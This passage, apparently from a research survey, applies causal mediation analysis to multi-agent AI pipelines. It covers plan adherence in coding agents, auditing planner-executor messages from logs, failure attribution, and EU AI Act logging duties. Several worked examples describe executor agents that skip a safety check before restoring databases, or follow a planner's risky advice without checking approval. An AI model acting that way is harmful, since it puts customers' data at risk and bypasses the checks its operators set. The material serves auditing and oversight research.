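PPC is the share of the plan's phases that occur, POC is the share that first occur in the right order, and PPF falls when the run includes phases outside the plan. A run that only navigates and patches scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so its compliance is 0.63. An agent that completes all four phases in order but also runs the project's existing tests, which are outside the plan, has a compliance of 0.93, even though Liu and colleagues consider those tests useful.

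Thangarajah and colleagues cite this work as showing that plan quality and adherence are the main drivers of success. The published results are more mixed. Average compliance under the standard plan was:

| Model | All issues: resolved | All issues: unresolved | Hard issues: resolved | Hard issues: unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
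| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Across all issues, the difference in plan-following between resolved and unresolved issues was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly less on the issues it resolved, but among hard issues it followed the plan more on those it resolved.

Liu and colleagues explain that GPT-5 mini often skips reproducing the bug on easy issues and keeps closer to the plan on harder ones. Difficulty then affects both adherence and success, and can create an association between them. Suppose half the issues are easy, and an agent follows the plan on 20% of easy issues and 80% of hard ones. It resolves 80% of easy issues and 30% of hard ones whether or not it follows the plan. Its success rate is then

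$$0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.3=0.40$$

when it follows the plan and

$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.3=0.70$$

when it doesn't. Following the plan appears to cost 30 points, although it has no effect at all.

Failure can also cause low compliance. A run that crashes before producing a patch can't validate one, so its compliance score is low. When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction phase from the plan, DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed tool calls on 349 issues, and many of its runs ended early. Its average compliance in that condition was 0.76 on resolved issues and 0.63 on unresolved ones.

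An agent may carry out the steps in a plan without being influenced by it. With no plan in its instructions, Devstral-small still went through the four phases in most runs, presumably because it had learned this way of working in training. Its high compliance is therefore weak evidence that it uses the plan. The difference in compliance between runs with and without the plan would be a better measure of the plan's influence on adherence.

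A plan can help even an agent that follows it poorly. Removing the plan lowered the success of all four models, and DeepSeek-R1, which had the lowest compliance, lost much more than Devstral-small. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) reports a similar result within single models. On a benchmark of claims about tables, asking models to write an intermediate structure raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.49. But when the researchers edited the structure, the answers scored only about 0.22 on a strict measure of whether they followed it. Agents can also succeed while breaking the plan. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), some successful runs included steps outside the plan that appeared productive.

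The plan variants Liu and colleagues tested provide better evidence than the compliance scores, because the researchers changed the text themselves. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four models. Moving the patch before the reproduction phase hardly mattered for DeepSeek-V3, which resolved 191 issues with the standard order and 196 with the new one. Among issues with stable results across reruns, its success rate instead fell from 38.3% to 38%. Removing one phase sometimes did more harm than removing the whole plan, but DeepSeek-R1's malformed tool calls show that changing the instructions can disrupt an agent in ways unrelated to the phase.

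These are message effects. Every issue gets the same plan, so the indirect effect is zero by design, as it was for the planner that wrote "check first" on every ticket.

### Which cells each study ran

The table lists how many of the four cells each study ran. It includes three studies in which the message was an internal state or a written chain of reasoning, because these come closer to the full design.

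| Study | What changed | Cells | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Real, placebo or no message | One | Message effect |
| Thangarajah and colleagues | Who wrote the plan, if anyone | One | Message effect, with extra computation when the baseline is no plan |
| Oota and colleagues, success | Own plan or none | One | Message effect of an own plan |
| Oota and colleagues, adherence | Nothing | One | Neither |
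| Liu and colleagues, adherence | Nothing | One | Neither |
| Liu and colleagues, plan versions | Wording of a fixed plan | One | Message effect; the NIE is zero |
| Gazzaev and colleagues | A fact only the sender reads | Two | NIE, for internal messages |
| Paul and colleagues | The problem and the reasoning | Three | NDE and NIE, for reasoning written by the same model or by GPT-4 |
| *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) | The history and the reasoning | Four | NDE and NIE, within one agent |

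Paul and colleagues didn't test the altered problem with its own reasoning, so their results don't give the total effect or the interaction. Gong and colleagues' experiments on draft answers also measure message effects. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' grid-world study, the planner did respond to a change, but they divided the effect among agents rather than messages.

Replaying an agent with its plan removed does not always isolate the message's effect either. In *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), researchers replayed household tasks with the plan deleted but all the agent's later thoughts and actions kept, then compared the model's internal states. The agent had written those thoughts with the plan in view, so they could still contain some of its content. The researchers call for controls using filler text of the same length and shuffled plans to isolate the effect of content.

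None of these studies ran all four cells with a separate planner and executor. *Computation, Not Memory* crossed two versions of an agent's history with the reasoning the agent wrote for each. In one version a file was locked, and in the other it wasn't. The table shows how often the agent moved the file in three of the cells:

| History | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
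|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Locked | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Unlocked | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked | Unlocked | 45 | 41 |

For Qwen3-8B, unlocking the file raised the rate of moves by 39 points in total. Changing only the reasoning raised it by 38 points, which is the pure indirect effect. The remainder, less than 2 points, is the total direct effect. For Qwen3.5-9B, all 39 points came through the reasoning.

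When the agents acted without reasoning, the history alone changed the rate by 12 points for Qwen3-8B and 21 for Qwen3.5-9B. So the agents could respond to the history directly, but hardly did so once they had reasoning to follow. A planner's message might replace an executor's own interpretation of the task in the same way, as when receivers in Gong and colleagues' study gave up answers that their own evidence supported.

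*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a weaker version of this pattern. The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another in 396 mismatched pairs. With about 90% of the transplanted reasoning in place, the agent's preferred action matched the reasoning in 68.9% of pairs, compared with 98.5% when prompt and reasoning agreed. Because the reasoning came from a different decision rather than another version of the same one, this is closer to swapping in a message from another task. Both results concern an agent's own reasoning, and an executor may give less weight to text presented as coming from another agent.

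### The experiment that would complete the set

Zhu's tasks need only a few changes to provide all four cells. The benign and risky worlds already differ in one fact, such as whether an approval exists. That fact could become the input if the agents were able to read it. The experiment would work as follows:

1. Write two status reports for each task, one showing that the approval exists ($x=1$) and one showing that it is missing ($x=0$).
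2. Give the planner each report in turn, collect ten messages for each, and save them.
3. Give the executor each report with each set of messages, and restore its memory, files and tools before every run.
4. Record whether it executes directly, along with whether the message recommended this and whether it mentioned the approval.
5. With the executor's report fixed, replace the message with nothing, a placebo, another task's message and one the executor writes itself using as much computation as the planner.
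6. Run the ordinary pipeline, with no intervention, on approved and unapproved tasks to check that the harness itself changes nothing.
7. Repeat with planners and executors from different developers, in every pairing.

The four cells in step 3 give both splits of the total effect, and step 5 gives the message effects on the same tasks. Recording mentions of the approval would help identify cases where the executor reacts to a contradiction between the message and its own report. The pairings in step 7 would separate how often a model gives risky advice from how readily it follows such advice, which Zhu's design could not do.

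In Zhu's results, executors that could not see the approval status took almost any advice they got, so their indirect effect would be close to the change in the planner's advice. If the planner recommended direct execution on 70% of approved tasks and 10% of unapproved ones, the effect would be about 60 percentage points. An executor that reads the status itself might reject advice to proceed when approval is missing. The pure indirect effect, which keeps the executor's report at "missing", would then be near zero, while the total indirect effect could still be large. An evaluator who tested only executors that can't see the status would miss this protection.

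The 200 task pairs in Zhu's catalogue should be enough to estimate the indirect effect. If the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, ten runs per task in each cell would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 points. This would require 8,000 executor runs for each pairing of models, compared with the 2,880 decisions in Zhu's main comparison for teams of four.

For coding agents, the input could be whether the issue names the faulty file. The planner and the executor would each read a version with or without the name, and the outcome would be whether the executor resolves the issue. A planner that reads the name would probably pass it on, so the indirect effect should be large when the executor's version omits the name and small when it includes it. The planner would have to leave the code unchanged, as it did in DCAS, and the executor would have to start from a fresh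 copy of the code, without the planner's notes or search history.

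## What can logs show when the system cannot be rerun?

An auditor may come to a case too late to run any of these experiments. Suppose customers of the hosting company complain, a year after the fact, about unchecked restores of large databases. By then the vendor has retired the model behind both agents, and the databases have changed. The auditor has only the logs, which record each ticket's header, some facts about the task, the planner's message and the executor's action. Both agents read the same header on every ticket, so the auditor has to estimate what the executor would have done if it had read an urgent header and a message the planner wrote for a routine ticket.

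### Combining two models

The usual approach is to fit two models to the logs:

- an outcome model, $\mu(x,m,c)$, for the probability that the executor skips the check, given the header, the message and the recorded facts about the task;
- a message model, $p(m\mid x,c)$, for the probability that the planner writes each message.

The auditor puts both models into the mediation formula, which weights the outcome model's predictions for an urgent header by the message model's probabilities for a routine header. For the larger database this again gives 21%, so the total indirect effect is 42 points if the formula's assumptions hold.

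### Turning text into features

Free-text messages rarely repeat, so the auditor has to reduce each one to a few features, such as whether it recommends running or checking. The analysis then omits everything else in the message.

Suppose the executor can't see the header, but the planner ends every message about an urgent ticket with "the customer is waiting". This sentence makes the executor hastier by as much as the urgent header did before. If the auditor records only the recommendation, the data look the same as before, and the estimated pure direct effect is 12 points. The true direct effect is zero, because all 54 points pass through the message.

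Adding the sentence as a feature doesn't help, because it appears on every urgent ticket and on no routine one. The logs therefore contain no urgent header without it, and positivity fails. If the system's configuration showed that the executor never received the header, that would settle the question.

Errors in labelling the messages also distort the estimates. Suppose a language model labels the recommendations and gets a random 10% of them wrong. The estimated total indirect effect falls from 42 points to 22, and the estimated pure direct effect rises from 12 to 32. The auditor should check a sample of labels by hand and correct the estimates for the error rate.

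### Weighting and multiply robust estimators

Weighting avoids the outcome model. The auditor takes the urgent tickets and reweights them until their messages have the same mix as those on routine tickets. The planner writes "run now" on 80% of urgent tickets and 10% of routine ones, so each urgent ticket with that message gets a weight of $0.1/0.8=0.125$. Each one with "check first" gets $0.9/0.2=4.5$. The weighted skip rate is

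$$0.8\times0.125\times0.75+0.2\times4.5\times0.15=0.21.$$

If urgent tickets are more common for some kinds of database, calculating the weights requires a third model, $\pi(x\mid c)$, for the probability of each header. The weights can become very unstable when a message is rare. If the planner wrote "check first" on only 1% of urgent tickets, each of those tickets would have a weight of 90, and ten of every thousand urgent tickets would largely determine the answer.

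Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser combined all three models in an estimator that is correct in large samples if any two of them are correct, whichever two those are. In the notation used here, it averages the following over tickets:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\eta(C)+\frac{\mathbf 1(x=0)}{\pi(0\mid C)}\big[\mu(1,M,C)-\eta(C)\big]\\
&\quad+\frac{\mathbf 1(x=1)}{\pi(1\mid C)}\,\frac{p(M\mid 0,C)}{p(M\mid 1,C)}\big[Y-\mu(1,M,C)\big],
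\end{aligned}
$$

where $\eta(C)=\sum_m\mu(1,m,C)\,p(m\mid 0,C)$ is the prediction from the outcome and message models. The second term uses the messages on routine tickets to correct errors in the message model, and the last uses the actions on urgent tickets to correct errors in the outcome model.

Suppose the outcome model predicts a 60% skip rate after "run now" on urgent tickets, but the true rate is 75%. The two-model estimate is then 19.5%. The last term adds $0.8\times0.125\times0.15=1.5$ points, giving the correct 21%.

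These methods assume that tickets don't affect one another. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Network Data with Graph Neural Network* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) extends multiply robust estimation to a single network whose members influence each other, and tests it on simulations and on an experiment with farmers' insurance. In its model, each member's mediator can depend on that member's own treatment but not on anyone else's. That restriction would rule out many agent networks, because their agents read one another's messages before writing their own.

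### When the logs omit a common cause

No estimator protects against a common cause that nobody logged. Suppose again that the executor ignores the planner's messages and both agents read a status file, which the logs don't include. The file shows a clean backup half the time, regardless of the header.

| | Clean | Not clean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner writes "run now", routine header | 20% | 0% | 10% |
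| Planner writes "run now", urgent header | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Executor skips check, routine header | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Executor skips check, urgent header | 90% | 10% | 50% |

On urgent tickets, the executor skips the check after 74% of "run now" messages and 26% of "check first" messages. The mediation formula weights these rates by how often the planner sends each message on routine tickets, which gives $0.1\times0.74+0.9\times0.26=31\%$. The auditor would therefore report an indirect effect of 19 points even though the messages have no effect, and more tickets would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

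Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce such a result. Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, describe its strength with two ratios, and assume that it is unrelated to the header. For tickets with the same message, the ratios are:

- $R_Y$, how many times likelier the executor is to skip the check in the riskiest state of the hidden cause than in the safest, under an urgent header;
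- $R_X$, the largest factor by which any state of the hidden cause is more common under one header than under the other.

The second ratio can exceed 1 even when the header is random. In the example, "run now" on a routine ticket guarantees a clean backup, but on an urgent ticket it is only 80% reliable. The two ratios combine into a bounding factor:

$$B=\frac{R_X R_Y}{R_X+R_Y-1}.$$

Ding and VanderWeele proved that the true natural direct effect, expressed as a ratio, is at least the estimated ratio divided by $B$. In this result, $R_X$ compares urgent tickets with routine ones. Reversing that comparison gives the same kind of limit for the total indirect effect. To explain away an estimated ratio $R$, both $R_X$ and $R_Y$ must be at least $R$, and the larger at least $R+\sqrt{R(R-1)}$.

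The false indirect effect has a ratio of $0.50/0.308=1.62$, so the thresholds are 1.62 and 2.63. The status file's ratios of 2.2 and 9 easily pass them. For the original executor, the ratio is $0.63/0.21=3$ and the thresholds are 3 and 5.4. A hidden cause would need a stronger influence on that executor than urgency, which at most triples its skip rate after a given message. An auditor might reasonably doubt that the logs missed such a strong cause, but the calculation can't rule it out.

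In Ding and VanderWeele's example, genetic variants raised the risk of lung cancer by a factor of 1.72 through routes other than smoking, with a confidence interval from 1.34 to 2.21. Explaining away the estimate would require ratios of at least 1.72 and 2.83. Lowering the bottom of the interval to 1 would require ratios of only 1.34 and 2.02, so it makes sense to report both pairs.

### Bounds

Bounds give the range of effects compatible with the data under weaker assumptions, and don't require guessing how strong a hidden cause is. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* calls bounds valid if they contain every possible value of the effect, and sharp if the effect could equal either end.

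If the logs record every ordinary common cause of the message and the action, but the auditor doesn't accept cross-world independence, the 21% becomes a range of 5% to 25%, as before. The pure direct effect lies between −4 and 16 points, which includes zero. The total indirect effect lies between 38 and 58 points, so the auditor can still conclude that the messages mattered.

If the auditor assumes only that the header was random, the total indirect effect could be anything from −30 to 63 points. No logs could rule out an indirect effect of zero under this assumption alone, because a hidden cause could always have produced both the message and the action. Logs can sometimes rule out a direct effect of zero. For example, if the planner writes "check first" on 95% of tickets under either header, but the executor skips the check much more often on urgent tickets, the messages can't explain most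 of the difference.

Splitting the header to redefine the effects as separable effects doesn't narrow the range that old logs give. The 2025 paper proves that, when only the treatment is random, the sharp bounds on separable effects are the same as those on natural effects.

The paper also derives new bounds on the natural direct effect when there are two mediators in sequence and only cross-world independence fails. In the hosting example, a reviewer might read the planner's message and write a second one before the executor acts. There are then eight natural direct effects, because the planner's message, the reviewer's own header and the planner's message as the reviewer reads it can each be set to the routine or urgent version.

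A second message can widen the range. If two events have probabilities $p$ and $q$, they occur together with a probability between $\max(0,p+q-1)$ and $\min(p,q)$. Suppose that on routine tickets both messages say "check first" 85% of the time, both say "run now" 5% of the time, and each of the two mixed pairs occurs 5% of the time. With an urgent header, the executor skips the check 15% of the time after two "check first" messages, 75% after two "run now" messages and 45% after either mixed pair. The mediation formula still gives a skip rate of 21% for an urgent header with routine-ticket messages. Applying the bounds to each pair of messages and adding the results gives a range of 0% to 30%, compared with 5% to 25% for one message. If the skip rate on urgent tickets were 63%, the estimated range for the total indirect effect would still exclude zero.

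### Finding the cause of a failure in a trace

Some researchers have tried to find which agent and which step caused a particular failure by analysing the trace alone. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, built a method that scores agents and steps using ideas from causal inference. It estimates what would have happened if an agent or step had performed normally, but, as Mahale notes, it does so from static logs without rerunning anything.

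To find the responsible agent, the method draws an arrow from each step to every step that uses its output, then reverses all the arrows. The reversed graph isn't a causal graph in the usual sense, because changing an executor's action can't alter a message that the planner has already sent. Ma and colleagues justify the reversal with an example in which an upstream agent's bad data makes a downstream agent fail, but there the cause runs in the same direction as the data. The reversed graph may still be useful for searching backwards from a failure, since accuracy in finding the responsible step fell from 36.2% to 28.1% without it.

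To find the step, the method reduces every step to four groups of features: technical complexity, interaction with other agents, timing and semantic consistency. "Run now" and "check first" could easily score alike on all of these. A theorem guarantees that the method eventually recovers the true causal structure, but the theorem in effect assumes that a learned summary of the run captures the common causes.

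The main test used Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. Some of the failures come from automatically generated systems with 5 to 10 steps, and others from hand-built systems with up to 130. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Method | Agent, generated | Agent, hand-built | Step, generated | Step, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
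| GPT-4o reads the whole trace | 54.3 | 55.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o reads step by step | 35.2 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| Ma and colleagues | 48.5 | 56.8 | 36.2 | 18.2 |

The method found the labelled step more often than the others, but still missed it most of the time. On the generated systems, it was worse at finding the labelled agent than GPT-4o reading the whole trace. The scores may also come from only about 18 failures, the tenth that Ma and colleagues set aside for testing. If so, each failure changes a score by at least 5 points.

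Even perfect accuracy would only mean agreeing with people who had read the same traces. Someone who saw "run now" followed by an unchecked restore would probably blame the planner, even if the executor had ignored the message and followed the status file.

A repair experiment provides better evidence because it changed the runs. Ma and colleagues took 50 failures, had GPT-4o rewrite the step that the method identified as the cause, and reran the task from that step. The diagnoses led to useful repairs, with a success rate of 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% after a random modification.

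This doesn't establish that the blamed steps caused the failures. The random modification lacked a chosen location and a specific suggestion, so we can't tell which one helped. The experiment also didn't test repairs based on a rival diagnosis, such as GPT-4o's own. Finally, improving a step can rescue a run that went wrong elsewhere, just as "check first" can stop the executor from doing an unchecked restore that its own reading of the header would otherwise have caused.

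Mahale designed an experiment to test traces more directly. It would rank the steps of real decisions by features that monitoring tools display, such as how long a step took and how much text it produced, then compare those rankings with effects measured by replay. Mahale published the plan without results because no suitable live system was available.

### What a log needs to contain

Mahale also worked out what a company would have to record for someone to attribute a decision later. The main requirements are:

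| Record | Problem without it |
|---|---|
| Order of the steps, and whose output each one used | Nobody can tell what the executor had read |
| Exact inputs and outputs of every step | There is no original message to replace |
| A fixed scoring rule that doesn't call a model | Variation in the scoring mixes with the effect |
| A key that reproduces each random draw | The replay uses different sampling noise |
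| Token probabilities at each draw | Maximal coupling is impossible |
| Model, software and hardware versions | A change in the infrastructure may look like an effect |
| What each tool read, and when | The replay takes place in a different environment |
| Whether each tool is safe to run again | A replay might overwrite a customer's database |

The first three rows and the type of each step let an auditor reconstruct what happened. The others make a replay possible. Mahale adds that companies should keep these records for as long as they keep the technical documentation, and that those that share a pipeline should use common identifiers so that someone can reassemble the whole run.

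Full inputs are the most valuable item in the logs for an auditor who can never rerun the system. A harness may shorten or reformat the planner's message before the executor receives it, and only the executor's input shows the message as delivered. That input also shows whatever else the executor read, such as the status file, so it records a common cause that would otherwise be hidden.

A company can record the random keys at almost no cost if it plans for them, but it cannot add them afterwards. Token probabilities are the most expensive item to record. Both matter only for questions about a single run. Nobody has yet tried to meet the specification, and Mahale reasoned about its costs without measuring them.

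A company could also build a small experiment into the live system. If the harness replaced the message with "check first" on a random 2% of tickets and logged each replacement, an auditor could later compare those tickets with the rest. This would show how much the planner's usual messages raise the rate of unchecked restores, even if a hidden cause influenced the behaviour of all the agents. Since the replacement is the cautious message, the main downside would be some unnecessary checks.

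### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (Springlex, *Article 12 Record-keeping*). The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation. These purposes concern the system as a whole, so a lender could comply without recording the messages between its agents.

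Article 12 sets minimum log contents for one class of system, remote biometric identification. According to the copy published by DATUREX, the logs must record the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Mahale points out that credit scoring has no such minimum. The European Commission has asked standards bodies to specify record-keeping, but it told them only to cover the elements of Article 12.

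According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Mahale contrasts this with ten years for the technical documentation. A description of the pipeline could therefore survive long after the record of what it did in a particular case has been deleted.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to *Article 86* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Mahale reads this as not covering the system's internal workings or which component caused its output.

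Mahale argues that this right has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the duty to keep logs that could support an explanation applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms the later date. It postponed the logging duty in Article 12 to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product legislation. It also gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, and the chapter that contains Article 86 isn't among the exceptions.

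However, the same regulation amended Article 111. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date, the Act now applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Every credit-scoring system in use in December 2026 was on the market before December 2027. "Operators" includes the organisations that use a system, so a lender could argue that it doesn't yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The regulation's preamble describes this grace period mainly as extra time for providers, so Mahale's reading remains possible. If the lender is right, private lenders currently owe neither the explanation nor the logs under the Act, and they would still owe neither after 2027 for systems whose design never changes significantly.
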